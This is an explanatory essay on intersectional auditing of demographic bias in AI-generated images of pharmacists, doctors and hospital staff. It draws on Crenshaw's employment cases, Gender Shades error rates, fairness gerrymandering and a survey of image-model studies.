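The published results of the pharmacist study give shares by gender and, separately, by skin tone. These are marginal shares, which count everyone with one trait regardless of their other traits. A joint distribution gives the share of every combination, such as light-skinned women or men with a mid skin tone. Adding up shares in the joint distribution gives the marginal shares, but the marginal shares are usually not enough to work out the joint distribution.

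A model can draw the right number of women and the right number of people from ethnic minorities, yet draw far too few women from ethnic minorities. A single-axis audit would miss this shortage because it checks one trait at a time. Finding it takes an intersectional audit, which checks combinations of traits.

### Three employment cases

The word "intersectional" comes from American law. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, Crenshaw (1989) argued that courts treated race and sex discrimination as separate problems and so often overlooked discrimination against Black women.

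In DeGraffenreid v General Motors (1976), five Black women sued over the company's seniority system. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job when it laid off its newest workers in a recession. The court found no sex discrimination because the company had hired women, all of them white, before 1964. It dismissed the race claim and recommended joining it to another race case against the company. The women objected that General Motors had discriminated against them specifically as Black women, but the court refused to combine the two claims. It warned against protecting new classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

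The court was in effect checking marginal shares. An employer that hires white women and Black men has both women and Black people on its payroll, and neither total shows that it has no Black women.

The outcome of Moore v Hughes Helicopters (1983) depended on the size of the group. Moore complained that the company had passed her over for promotion. The court ruled that she couldn't represent all the women there, because she had claimed discrimination only as a Black woman. She therefore couldn't use the figures for women as a whole, who held at most 6.6% of supervisory posts in the years at issue, and had to rely on the figures for Black women alone. The court calculated that promoting just two Black women would have brought their number to the expected level, and it declined to infer discrimination from so small a gap.

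In Payne v Travenol (1982), two Black women sued a pharmaceutical manufacturer on behalf of all the Black employees at one plant. The court let them represent only Black women, because it thought their interests might conflict with those of Black men. It then found extensive racial discrimination at the plant, but awarded back pay only to the Black women.

Crenshaw admits that these criticisms can look inconsistent. The General Motors court treated Black women as no different from white women, and the other two courts treated them as too different to represent anyone else. She answers that discrimination can come from several directions, like traffic at a crossroads. Black women may face the same discrimination as white women, the same discrimination as Black men, both at once, or a kind that only Black women face.

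An auditor of generated images therefore needs counts for each combination of race and gender, as well as the separate totals. If a model draws few minority women, the totals help show whether it draws few women overall, few minority people overall, or many of each but few people who are both.

### Error rates in face analysis

The *Gender Shades* audit shows how much we can miss by checking one trait at a time. Buolamwini and Gebru tested gender-guessing programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose three African and three European countries to include many people with dark skin, many with light skin, and roughly equal numbers of men and women. The table shows how often each program got the gender wrong, with "darker" meaning Fitzpatrick skin types IV to VI.

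| Program | All women | All darker | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 10.7% | 12.9% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 21.3% | 16.5% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 20.3% | 22.4% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's 10.7% error rate for women is an average of two very different rates, 20.8% for darker-skinned women and 1.7% for lighter-skinned women. The Face++ averages are even more misleading. Face++ made almost no mistakes on darker-skinned men, but its error rates of 16.5% on darker skin and 4.7% on lighter skin suggest a general problem with dark skin. A developer who saw only those two rates might have wasted effort collecting more photographs of darker-skinned men.

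The combined figures also show that error rates for darker-skinned women were much higher than the sum of the separate effects of gender and skin tone. Microsoft's program had an error rate of zero for lighter-skinned men, 6.0% for darker-skinned men and 1.7% for lighter-skinned women. Adding the two effects predicts about 7.7% for darker-skinned women, but the actual rate was 20.8%. For Face++, the same calculation predicts about 6%, but the actual rate was 34.5%.

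Photo quality could have caused some of this, since the pictures from the African parliaments were generally worse. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South African photographs, which had good resolution and consistent lighting. Microsoft's program got every man and every lighter-skinned woman right but misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women. A test of skin tone alone on those photographs would have shown an error rate of about 11% for darker-skinned people, even though the program made no mistakes on darker-skinned men.

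In all these results, a single-axis audit would still have detected a problem, even if it misjudged who was affected. But when an auditor counts people in pictures, the separate checks for race and gender can both come out perfect even when a group is missing.

### Fairness gerrymandering

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Politicians gerrymander when they draw electoral districts to favour one party. In fairness gerrymandering, a program's results are fair on average for each broad group but very unfair to people with some combination of traits, whether or not anybody intended it.

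In their example, a population is split evenly by gender (men and women) and by race (Black and white), and the two are independent. A program accepts every Black man and every white woman, and rejects every Black woman and every white man. It still passes any test of race or gender alone, because it accepts half the men, half the women, half the Black people and half the white people.

To rule this out, Kearns and colleagues require that for every group g on a chosen list,

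α(g) · β(g) ≤ γ

Here α(g) is the group's share of the population, β(g) is the difference between the group's acceptance rate and the overall rate, and γ is the largest unfairness the auditor will tolerate. In the example, Black women are a quarter of the population and their acceptance rate is 50 points below average, so α(g) × β(g) is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Women as a whole are half the population and are accepted at the average rate, so the product for them is 0.5 × 0 = 0.

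An image model doesn't accept or reject anyone, but the definition carries over if we imagine the model choosing its pharmacists from the real register. Suppose it picks members of group g at rate r_g and picks people in general at rate r. If Q(g) is the group's share of the register, its share of the pictures is P(g) = Q(g) · r_g / r. Rearranging gives

α(g) · β(g) = r · |P(g) − Q(g)|

Apart from the constant r, the measure is just the gap between the group's share of the pictures and its share of the profession.

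Kearns and colleagues found similar failures when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data. A later survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes follow-up tests in which common techniques for making programs fairer often equalised results across broad groups but left substantial gaps between combinations of those groups.

### A hundred pharmacists

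Take 100 pharmacists, of whom 62 are women and 49 belong to ethnic minorities, which is roughly the British register. Let k be the number of minority women. The two totals fix everything else:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minority** | k | 49 − k | 49 |
| **White** | 62 − k | k − 11 | 51 |
| **Total** | 62 | 38 | 100 |

Neither the number of white men, k − 11, nor the number of minority men, 49 − k, can be negative. The totals are therefore consistent with any whole number k from 11 to 49.

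| | Minority women | White women | Minority men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and ethnicity unrelated | 30 | 32 | 19 | 19 |
| British register (estimate) | 28 | 34 | 21 | 17 |
| Fewest minority women | 11 | 51 | 38 | 0 |
| Most minority women | 49 | 13 | 0 | 38 |

A model whose pictures matched the third row would have the right number of women and the right number of people from minorities, so its total variation distance from the register would be zero on each trait. But compared with the first row, it has 19 too few minority women, 19 too many white women, 19 too many minority men and 19 too few white men. The joint distance is

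½ × (19 + 19 + 19 + 19) / 100 = 0.38

It is 0.34 when measured against the estimated British register. Either way, about a third of the people in the pictures would have to change category.

A model might draw a white man unless the prompt specifies otherwise, and its developer might add a step that rewrites prompts to make the pictures more diverse. If that step usually adds one word, such as "female" or "Asian", most of the pictures will show white women or Asian men. Adding "female" to 51% of prompts, "Asian" to 38% and both to the remaining 11% would produce exactly the third row. A developer who then checked the totals for gender and ethnicity would conclude that the fix had worked.

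A group can disappear this way only if its gender's share and its race's share add up to 100% or less. In Britain, the shares for women and minorities add up to 111%, so at least 11% of the pharmacists have to be minority women. White men can disappear, because men make up 38% and white people 51%. In South Africa, where women are 66.3% of pharmacists and Black Africans 34.6%, a model could match both totals while fewer than one in a hundred of its pharmacists were Black women.

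The gap between the lowest and highest possible numbers equals the smallest of the four totals. In the British example, that total is the 38 men, which matches 49 − 11. The range is therefore narrow when a model draws almost only men or almost only white people, and widest when both traits are split evenly. As developers improve a model on gender and race separately, it becomes harder to check with separate totals.

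### What published totals leave open

*Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* lists gender and race separately for 400 pictures from each of three models. The possible numbers of women who weren't classed as white follow from those totals:

| Model | Women | People not classed as white | Possible number of women not classed as white |
|---|---|---|---|
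| DALL-E | 54 | 22 | 0 to 22 |
| Midjourney | 122 | 100 | 0 to 100 |
| Imagen | 198 | 194 | 0 to 194 |

Imagen was by far the most balanced of the three on both traits, but its separate totals for ethnicity and gender would fit with women of colour appearing in nearly half its pictures or in none. The raters who labelled the pictures could settle this by counting each combination of ethnicity and gender. That count would be less certain than the count for gender alone, because the raters disagreed about ethnicity in 176 of the 1,200 pictures and about gender in only one.

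For the pharmacist study, the range depends on whether the pictures showed individuals or groups. There is no uncertainty about the 30 portraits, because everyone in them was a light-skinned man. Every other combination of skin tone and gender was missing.

Cuevas Crespo reports that, across portraits and group pictures, 69% of the people DALL-E 3 drew were men, 29.7% were women, and 6.5% had a mid skin tone. Women with a mid skin tone could have made up anywhere from 0% to 6.5% of the people drawn. If there were none, every woman had light skin. If they made up 6.5%, more than a fifth of the women had a mid skin tone and all the men had light skin. Everyone with a mid skin tone appeared in the group pictures, but that doesn't narrow the range unless the groups averaged fewer than two people.

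The same totals put light-skinned men at between 62.5% and 69% of everyone drawn. That range is again 6.5 percentage points wide, which hardly matters for such a large group. For women with a mid skin tone, the same uncertainty means they could have been a small share of the people drawn or missing entirely. The reported figures are good evidence that light-skinned men dominated, but they give almost no evidence about the skin tones of the women DALL-E 3 drew.

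### Missing benchmarks and small samples

An auditor who has counted each combination of gender and ethnicity in the pictures still needs workforce figures to compare with those counts, but workforce statistics often report gender and ethnicity in separate tables. The estimate that 28% of British pharmacists are minority women is possible only because Howells and colleagues also report the share of women pharmacists who belong to minorities. Without that figure, anywhere from 11 to 49 of every 100 pharmacists could have been minority women.

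This matters most for a model that gets both totals right. Its number of minority women must then also lie between 11 and 49, so nobody could prove from the totals that it differed from the real number. To get around this, an auditor could assume that gender and ethnicity are unrelated. For British pharmacists, that estimate would have been only about two points out, but the auditor can't know in advance whether another profession is similar.

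Combinations of race and gender are also smaller than the groups they belong to, so measuring them takes more pictures. If a researcher generates 40 portraits of British pharmacists and four show minority women, the share is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 23%. That interval is low enough to conclude that the model draws a smaller share of minority women than the 28% on the register, but too wide to tell whether it draws them 5% or 20% of the time.

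Measuring a group's share to within a quarter of its true value takes about 160 pictures if the share is 28%, and about 2,000 if it is 3%. Some groups are much smaller. If women are as common among Indigenous Australian pharmacists as among Australian pharmacists generally, Indigenous women are about 0.2% of the profession. A model that drew them at that rate would have to generate about 1,500 portraits to have a 95% chance of showing at least one.

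Buolamwini and Gebru faced the same difficulty with photographs of real people. One US government test set they examined had 500 people, only 22 of them darker-skinned women. If a program had misclassified eight of those 22, the true error rate could have been anywhere from about 20% to 57%. Their own test set had about 270 such women. The problem is easier to solve with image generators in one respect, because a researcher can always produce more pictures.

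### Do the combinations ever end?

The judge in the General Motors case worried that protected groups would multiply without limit, and he was partly right. Two genders, five racial categories, four age bands and three skin tones make 120 combinations, and adding disability would double that. Checking only pairs of traits wouldn't solve the problem, because a model could get every pair right and still never draw an older Black woman.

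Kearns and colleagues agree that nobody can demand fairness for every conceivable group, because one can always define a group after the fact as "everyone the program got wrong". Similarly, someone who looked through 100 generated pharmacists could find that none was a left-handed, red-haired woman over 60. Kearns and colleagues therefore check only groups that fairly simple rules can pick out from a set list of traits.

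With that restriction, the number of pictures needed grows slowly as groups are added. To estimate every group's share to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence for all of them at once, a standard bound gives about 1,000 pictures for four groups and about 2,100 for 1,024 groups. Finding the worst-treated group can be harder. With many traits, it is in general as difficult as some problems with no known fast method. An audit of gender and race avoids this difficulty because a researcher can count every combination. On a dataset of American communities with 18 protected traits, Kearns and colleagues could search effectively using ordinary regression.

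However, a margin of five points can't detect the absence of a group that makes up 0.2% of a profession. The product α · β has the same weakness, since a group that small can disappear completely and barely change it. Kearns and colleagues accept this limitation in exchange for reliable statistics. The list of groups can therefore be finite, but auditors can't choose it using statistics alone. An auditor who cares about Indigenous women pharmacists has to include them for another reason, such as a history of exclusion, and then collect a much larger sample.

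Crenshaw instead replies that courts apply the worry selectively. White men who allege reverse discrimination also rely on a combination of race and sex, because the employer they sue may treat white women and Black men well. Crenshaw found no case in which a court had rejected such a claim for combining them. In the example of the 100 pharmacists, white men were the group that disappeared completely, and an audit that checked gender and ethnicity separately would not have detected their absence either.

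### What a count leaves out

Some scholars would object that Crenshaw didn't have a table of combinations in mind. She wrote in 1989 that adding Black women to an existing framework can't solve the problem, because their experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism".

*Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues, 2025) describes two models of intersectionality. In the additive model, disadvantages add up. In the interactive model, they combine to produce a disadvantage that neither would produce alone. Shukla and colleagues think most fairness research in AI, including the work of Kearns and colleagues, is closer to the additive model. Their method changes one trait in a prompt and measures how the others change. In one test, specifying that an athlete was South Asian made the people in the pictures mostly men.

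That is a useful addition, but counting people by race and gender together doesn't assume that the two effects simply add up. *Gender Shades* reports error rates for each combination, and darker-skinned women fared far worse than the two separate effects would predict. The General Motors case also began with a count of the Black women the company had hired before 1964. An empty category is strong evidence of exclusion, but a filled one is much weaker evidence of fairness because the count doesn't show how the people in it live or how a model portrays them.

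Howells and colleagues studied how ethnicity and gender together affect working life by interviewing 28 women pharmacists in Greater Manchester, 18 from ethnic minorities and 10 white. Some difficulties were common to both groups. Women who worked part-time tended to lose chances of training and promotion, and one head of department told a Black pharmacist returning from maternity leave that a manager couldn't work part-time.

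Other experiences differed by ethnicity. Almost half the minority women had originally wanted to study medicine, but none of the white women mentioned this. Some Asian women said their families respected self-employment and thought of a pharmacist as someone who runs a business. All seven locums (self-employed pharmacists who fill temporary gaps) came from minorities.

A few women described experiences that involved being both a woman and a member of a minority. One British Pakistani pharmacist felt at a disadvantage as a Muslim woman because senior colleagues often socialised over alcohol. She believed she got her first management job sooner because an Asian woman in management recommended her. Most of the women said they had not experienced ethnic discrimination, and Howells and colleagues found only limited evidence that it shaped careers. However, they recruited through acquaintances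 in one city and acknowledge that a white interviewer may have put off women with worse experiences.

The cited workforce figures also show that "minority women" is a broad category. In hospitals, minority women are less likely than white women to be managers and almost three times as likely to be locums. In community pharmacies, Black and Chinese women are more likely to be managers than white or Asian women. The Australian study used DALL-E 3 to generate images of hospital and community pharmacists separately. A British version would need a different benchmark for each setting, and would have to count Black, Chinese and South Asian women separately to find out whether one of those groups was missing.

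## What studies of other professions found

Researchers have run similar tests on AI-generated images of doctors, nurses, hospital managers and people in many other jobs. In most of these tests, the images included too many white people. The gender results are much less consistent. Some sets of images contain almost no women and others mostly women, and the same model can produce both.

### American and British doctors

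For *Demographic Representation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Images of Physicians* (2024), Lee, Morcos and colleagues asked five image generators for pictures of American doctors in February and March 2024. They used four prompts, such as "photo of a physician in the United States", and collected 200 single-face images from each generator. Of the 1,000 doctors pictured, 93% were men, compared with 62% of real American doctors, and 82% were white, compared with 63%.

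| Generator | Women | White | Black | Asian | Latino |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 21% | 90% | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Imagine AI Art Generator | 0% | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Jasper Art | 3% | 54% | 29% | 15% | 0% |
| Midjourney | 8% | 79% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Runway | 6% | 92% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Real US doctors | 38% | 63% | 6% | 21% | 7% |

The pictures underrepresented mainly Asian and Latino doctors. Asian people made up 4% of the generated doctors overall and 21% of the real ones. Black people made up 12% of the generated doctors, about twice their real share, and half of them came from Jasper Art. Judged only by its percentage of white doctors, Jasper Art was the most accurate generator, but its share of Black doctors was nearly five times the real one, and it produced almost no women.

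Sutera, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Medicine*, used DALL-E 2 to make 100 pictures for each of 19 medical specialties, with the prompt "An American" followed by the specialist's title. Compared with the real workforce, women were significantly underrepresented in six specialties and significantly overrepresented in seven. The six included the three largest specialties, internal medicine, family medicine and paediatrics, where women's share was too low by 18, 18 and 27 percentage points respectively. Compared with doctors still in training, women were underrepresented in 12 specialties.

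The race figures from that study are rough. All four raters had to agree on a person's race. If they didn't, the person went into an "other or unknown" category, which held 46% of the psychiatrists. Sutera and colleagues therefore ran no statistical tests on race. Still, Black people had a larger share of the pictures than of the workforce in 18 of the 19 specialties, consistent with the results of Lee and colleagues.

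In Britain, Hartley and Fisher (2025) made 1,200 pictures of doctors in 30 specialties for *Seeing Is Believing*, using two free tools, Microsoft Designer (which used DALL-E 3) and DeepAI. Men made up 82% of the doctors pictured, compared with 47% of recent recruits to specialist training in England. Neither tool produced any female general practitioners, orthopaedic surgeons or urologists. Comparing the pictures with all specialists would give a smaller gap, because younger doctors are more often women. BMJ Group puts women at 40% of the UK specialist register in 2024, which would reduce the excess of men from 35 percentage points to about 22.

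### DALL-E 3 from one study to the next

For their study of critical care, Choi and colleagues used each of three models to make 300 pictures of doctors who treat adults and 300 of doctors who treat children.

| | Women, adult care | Non-white, adult care | Women, paediatric care | Non-white, paediatric care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 78.3% | 90.0% | 77.3% | 88.3% |
| Midjourney 6.0 | 9.3% | 43.3% | 20.7% | 53.0% |
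| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 19.7% | 40.7% | 60.3% | 46.0% |
| Real US specialists | 27.3% | 45.6% | 49.6% | 36.5% |

For adult care, Midjourney's share of non-white people was within about two percentage points of the real figure, but women appeared only a third as often as they do in the profession. DALL-E 3 greatly overrepresented both women and non-white people. Its share of women was about the same for adult and paediatric care, whereas the other two models showed more women for paediatric care, as in reality.

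Choi and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have adjusted DALL-E 3 to show under-represented groups more often, though they had no way to check. If it did, the adjustment had very uneven effects:

| People drawn by DALL-E 3 | Source | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Australian pharmacists, single portraits | The 2024 pharmacist study | 0% |
| Hospital executives | *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* | 13.5% |
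| British doctors in 30 specialties | Hartley and Fisher | 21% |
| Adult critical care doctors | Choi and colleagues | 78.3% |
| Surgeons | Hammad and Sowah | 82% |

The contrast is sharpest within intensive care. Beldagli, Aydin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions*, asked DALL-E 3 for "intensive care specialists" in the summer of 2025, and 24% of those depicted were women. A year earlier, Choi and colleagues had asked for much the same job, "a physician specialising in critical care medicine" for adult patients, and the share of women was more than three times as high.

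Differences in the jobs, the wording of the prompts and the tools used to reach the model are likelier causes of the differing results than updates by OpenAI. In March 2024, Currie, Hewis and colleagues (2024), in *Gender and Ethnicity Bias of Text-to-Image Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, found that 65.6% of the radiologists and other imaging staff DALL-E 3 drew were men. The images of mostly female critical care doctors date from July and August, and those of mostly male executives from October. Updates alone would have had to shift the model toward drawing women and then back toward men within months. Changing only the job title can move the share of women DALL-E 3 draws from none among hospital chief executives to 54% among chief nursing officers. The job title is unlikely to explain the gap between the two intensive care results, though, because both teams asked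 for much the same job.

The share of women in Midjourney 6.0's images also varied. *Representation of intensivists’ race/ethnicity, sex, and age by artificial intelligence* (Gisselbaek, Suppan and colleagues, 2024) found that women made up 30% of its "medical intensivists", close to the real 27.9%, and 58% of its "surgical intensivists", well above the real 35.7%. Choi and colleagues found 9.3% women in images from the same version.

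That earlier study also tested an OpenAI model, which generated one woman among 100 surgical intensivists. Choi and colleagues got the opposite result and think a newer version of the model may explain it, because the earlier team called its model "ChatGPT DALL-E 2". But ChatGPT had used DALL-E 3 since late 2023, so the label may be wrong and both teams may have tested the same model.

### Rank and type of job

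Beldagli and colleagues compared ranks within three related fields. They generated 100 single portraits for each of ten roles with each of four models, plus 400 group pictures. The table gives the percentage of men in the single portraits.

| Role | DALL-E 3 | Gemini | Leonardo AI | Midjourney | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia resident (trainee) | 80 | 64 | 68 | 33 | 61 |
| Anaesthesia specialist | 71 | 74 | 57 | 64 | 67 |
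| Head of anaesthesia | 98 | 61 | 89 | 44 | 73 |
| Intensive care fellow (trainee) | 96 | 99 | 60 | 63 | 80 |
| Intensive care specialist | 76 | 65 | 9 | 82 | 58 |
| Head of intensive care | 92 | 53 | 62 | 92 | 75 |
| Pain fellow (trainee) | 97 | 95 | 91 | 18 | 75 |
| Pain specialist | 100 | 74 | 66 | 57 | 74 |
| Head of pain department | 92 | 56 | 76 | 90 | 79 |
| Anaesthesia technician | 86 | 61 | 5 | 18 | 43 |

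Beldagli and colleagues conclude that the skew towards men grows with rank. On average that holds in anaesthesia, but in intensive care the trainees were the most male group. Gemini reversed the expected order in two specialties, drawing men as 99% of fellows and 53% of heads in intensive care, and as 95% of fellows and 56% of heads in pain medicine. The job title may be partly responsible, since "fellow" is also an everyday word for a man. It can't have had that effect on every model, because Midjourney drew 82% of the pain fellows as women.

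The study has no workforce figures, so it can't show whether images with 92% or 98% men overstate the real share of department heads who are men. The models differed less from one another in the group pictures, and Midjourney's were almost evenly split between men and women. Most people in the group pictures still looked white.

The link between rank and race looks stronger. *Beyond the stereotypes* (Gisselbaek, Minsart and colleagues, 2024) tested DALL-E 2 and Midjourney on six kinds of anaesthetist, with 100 pictures of each. White people made up 64% of DALL-E 2's pictures overall but 96% of its department heads, compared with 83% and 88% for Midjourney. The three raters' agreement on the race of DALL-E 2's department heads was very low (a kappa of 0.13), but a low kappa is common when nearly everyone looks white, so it doesn't cast much doubt on the 96%.

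Hospital executives show that rank alone doesn't determine gender. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* covers four jobs at the same senior level, with 100 pictures of each from each model. The percentages of men were:

| Job | DALL-E 3 | Midjourney 6.0 | Imagen 3 | Real US hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 100 | 96 | 68 | 73 |
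| Chief financial officer | 100 | 84 | 42 | 65 |
| Chief medical officer | 100 | 91 | 53 | 86 |
| Chief nursing officer | 46 | 7 | 38 | 9 |
| Average distance from reality, in points | 28 | 12 | 22 | |

DALL-E 3 drew women only as nursing chiefs, and even there it drew far fewer than in the real workforce. Imagen drew too many women as finance and medical chiefs and too many men as nursing chiefs, and these errors cancelled out to give a nearly even gender split across all four jobs. Midjourney matched the workforce most closely in individual jobs, although its overall share of 69.5% men makes it look more biased than Imagen. The researchers could compare only gender with the workforce because they found no published figures on the race of real hospital executives.

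Women made up 76% of the medical students in the pictures that Bui and colleagues examined, but only 21% of the doctors that DALL-E 2 drew for Lee and colleagues. The real US figures are 54% and 38%, a much smaller gap. The two studies differed in prompts and dates, so the job may not explain all of the gap in the pictures. In the student pictures, Black and Latino students more often wore scrubs, while white students often wore white coats or collared shirts.

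### Changing one word

The 24 ChatGPT pictures of doctors that BMJ Group describes come from an exercise by the British GP Sati Heer-Stavert in December 2025. The prompts asked for "an NHS", "a UK" or "a US" doctor in each of eight specialties. He started a new chat for every picture and switched off saved memory, so earlier requests couldn't influence later ones. All six women were obstetricians or paediatricians, two for each version of the prompt. That detail makes it possible to work out every combination of race and gender:

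| Word in the prompt | White men | White women | Minority men | Minority women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "UK" | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "NHS" | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| "US" | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If "UK" and "NHS" had the same effect, the 16 doctors would split this cleanly by race only about once in 6,400 attempts. The prompts with "US" produced eight doctors, and the only two women were also the only two from ethnic minorities. This is much weaker evidence of a pattern, because it would happen about once in 28 attempts even if gender and ethnicity were unrelated.

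Obstetrics and paediatrics have the highest shares of women of any specialties in Britain, at 63% and 61%. The pattern would fit a model that draws the more common gender in each specialty, but one picture per prompt and specialty is too few to tell.

Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, tested the effect of single words on a much larger scale. They ran six downloadable models on their own computers, so no hidden step could rewrite the prompts. They asked for a "portrait" of a cardiologist, hospital director, nurse, paramedic or surgeon, either with no adjective or with "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate" or "neutral" in front. They generated 100 pictures for each combination of model, job and wording, 15,000 in all, and sorted them by gender by hand but didn't record race.

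Adding "beautiful" to the prompt never raised the share of men for any model or role, and often lowered it sharply. Among Stable Diffusion 3.5's paramedics, it fell from 79% to 21%. Vandewiele and colleagues also conclude that "corporate" favours men, but their full results clearly support this for only one model, FLUX.1-dev, where the share of men among surgeons rose from 17% to 67%. In HiDream-I1-dev, the same word cut the share of men among hospital directors from 72% to 25%. Some models' images changed little with any of the adjectives. Qwen-Image drew every surgeon and hospital director as a man whichever adjective the prompt contained.

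The language of the prompt can matter as much as its wording. For *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) generated 21,140 pictures with five models, using English and German prompts for 151 occupations. A face-analysis program classed 68% of the people in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's pictures as white with English prompts and 97% with German ones. For DALL-E 3, which can translate German prompts into English while rewriting them, the share rose only from 43% to 46%. Some increase could be reasonable if a German prompt implies a German setting.

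Klassert and colleagues also report that German prompts reduced gender bias in most types of work. In technical jobs, for example, women's share was 34% in German and 26% in English. However, a quarter of the German prompts used a feminine job title, such as "Buchhalterin" (female accountant). If the average includes those prompts and they always produced women, the share for the other German prompts would be

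(0.34 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.12

or about 12%, less than half the English figure. German would then have made the gender gap worse. The results for prompts that simply used the masculine job title point the same way, with more than 80% men for two of the models.

### Newer models are not reliably closer to the workforce

Gupta and Brown gave the same prompts to four generations of Stable Diffusion, allowing a direct comparison between versions. They also compared the images with American employment figures.

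| Model, oldest first | Men | Women's share minus real share, average | People classed as white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | −27.1 points | 56.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | −27.6 points | 57.1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 81.0% | −31.2 points | 60.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | −20.4 points | 62.0% |

The gender gap grew with Stable Diffusion XL and then shrank with version 3, while the share of white people rose slowly throughout. This improvement in the gender gap came mainly from jobs that women usually hold, such as teaching and social work. In version 3, 98% of pilots were men, up from 80–88% in earlier versions, which Gupta and Brown call a step backwards. But 91% of American pilots are men, so version 3 was off by seven points, and some earlier versions were off by more because they showed too few men.

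All these gender figures depend on a face-analysis program called DeepFace, and there is a reason to distrust it. It classed 40% of Stable Diffusion XL's nurses as men, while Vandewiele and colleagues, who sorted pictures by hand, found no men among 500 nurses from the same model. The two studies used different prompts, and Gupta and Brown made smaller pictures than the model was designed for, which could have made the faces harder to read. They checked DeepFace's labels on 50 pictures and agreed with 48, but a check that small could easily miss a tendency to label women as men in a few occupations.

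If DeepFace often made that mistake, the models would underrepresent women less than the table suggests, especially in jobs such as nursing. The comparison between generations would also be less certain, because better pictures might produce fewer labelling errors. The result for scientists is harder to dismiss, because women are 48% of American scientists but only 1–18% of those pictured, depending on the model.

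Vandewiele and colleagues' hand-sorted pictures don't show steady progress either. The percentages of men, averaged over the five versions of each prompt, were:

| Model | Released | Cardiologists | Hospital directors | Paramedics | Surgeons | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | July 2023 | 93 | 82 | 63 | 97 | 0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | August 2024 | 73 | 17 | 9 | 23 | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | October 2024 | 92 | 85 | 67 | 92 | 0 |
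| HiDream-I1-dev | April 2025 | 96 | 43 | 93 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 0 |
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | September 2025 | 93 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The three newest models drew no female surgeons in 1,500 pictures, and no model drew a male nurse. FLUX.1-dev's tendency to draw women probably isn't specific to these prompts, because Klassert and colleagues, who used a program to label the faces, found the same tendency across 151 occupations.

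DALL-E 3 was the oldest of the five models Klassert and colleagues compared, but it had the most even gender split and the lowest share of white people. Visitors to their website compared pairs of models and, in 459 votes on bias, rated DALL-E 3 best overall. They rated it worst on image quality. However, the visitors judged the pictures against their own expectations of society, not workforce figures.

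### Race and gender together

Only two of these studies give enough information to estimate all four combinations of gender and a white or non-white appearance:

| Study | People drawn | Pictures | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | US doctors | 1,000 | Separate totals |
| Sutera and colleagues | US doctors by specialty | 1,900 | Separate totals |
| Choi and colleagues | Critical care doctors | 1,800 | Separate totals |
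| Beldagli and colleagues | Anaesthesia, pain and intensive care staff | 4,400 | Separate totals |
| *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* | Hospital executives | 1,200 | Separate totals |
| Bui and colleagues | Medical students | 300 | Separate totals |
| Gupta and Brown | 20 occupations | 8,000 | Separate totals |
| Klassert and colleagues | 151 occupations | 21,140 | Separate totals |
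| Hartley and Fisher | British doctors | 1,200 | Gender only |
| Vandewiele and colleagues | Hospital staff | 15,000 | Gender only |
| BMJ Group | British and US doctors | 24 | Combinations can be worked out |
| *Beyond the stereotypes* | Anaesthetists | 1,200 | Combinations can be worked out |

Separate totals for gender and race can still show that a combined group is over- or under-represented if the totals are extreme. In Choi and colleagues' study, 78.3% of the adult critical care doctors that DALL-E 3 drew were women and 90% were non-white. At least 68.3% were therefore non-white women, who make up at most 27.3% of the real specialty. White men were at most 10% of the doctors drawn, compared with at least 27% of real specialists.

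Lee and colleagues' totals suggest that image generators underrepresent non-white women among doctors. Based on the totals for each generator, at most 5% of the 1,000 doctors pictured could be non-white women. Among real American doctors, the share is about 14% if race and gender are unrelated.

*Beyond the stereotypes* gives the share of men among white and non-white anaesthetists separately. In DALL-E 2's pictures, men made up 78.1% of the white people and 61.9% of the others. In Midjourney's, they made up 77.2% of the white people and 89% of the others. Multiplying these figures by each racial group's share gives the approximate mix:

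| Model | White men | White women | Non-white men | Non-white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 50% | 14% | 23% | 14% |
| Midjourney 5.1 | 64% | 19% | 15% | 2% |

The two models produced fairly similar shares of women, 28% and 21%, but non-white women were almost absent from Midjourney's pictures and about seven times as common in DALL-E 2's. Among members of the American Society of Anesthesiologists, 29.8% are women and 61.1% are white, so non-white women would make up about 12% of members if gender and race were unrelated.

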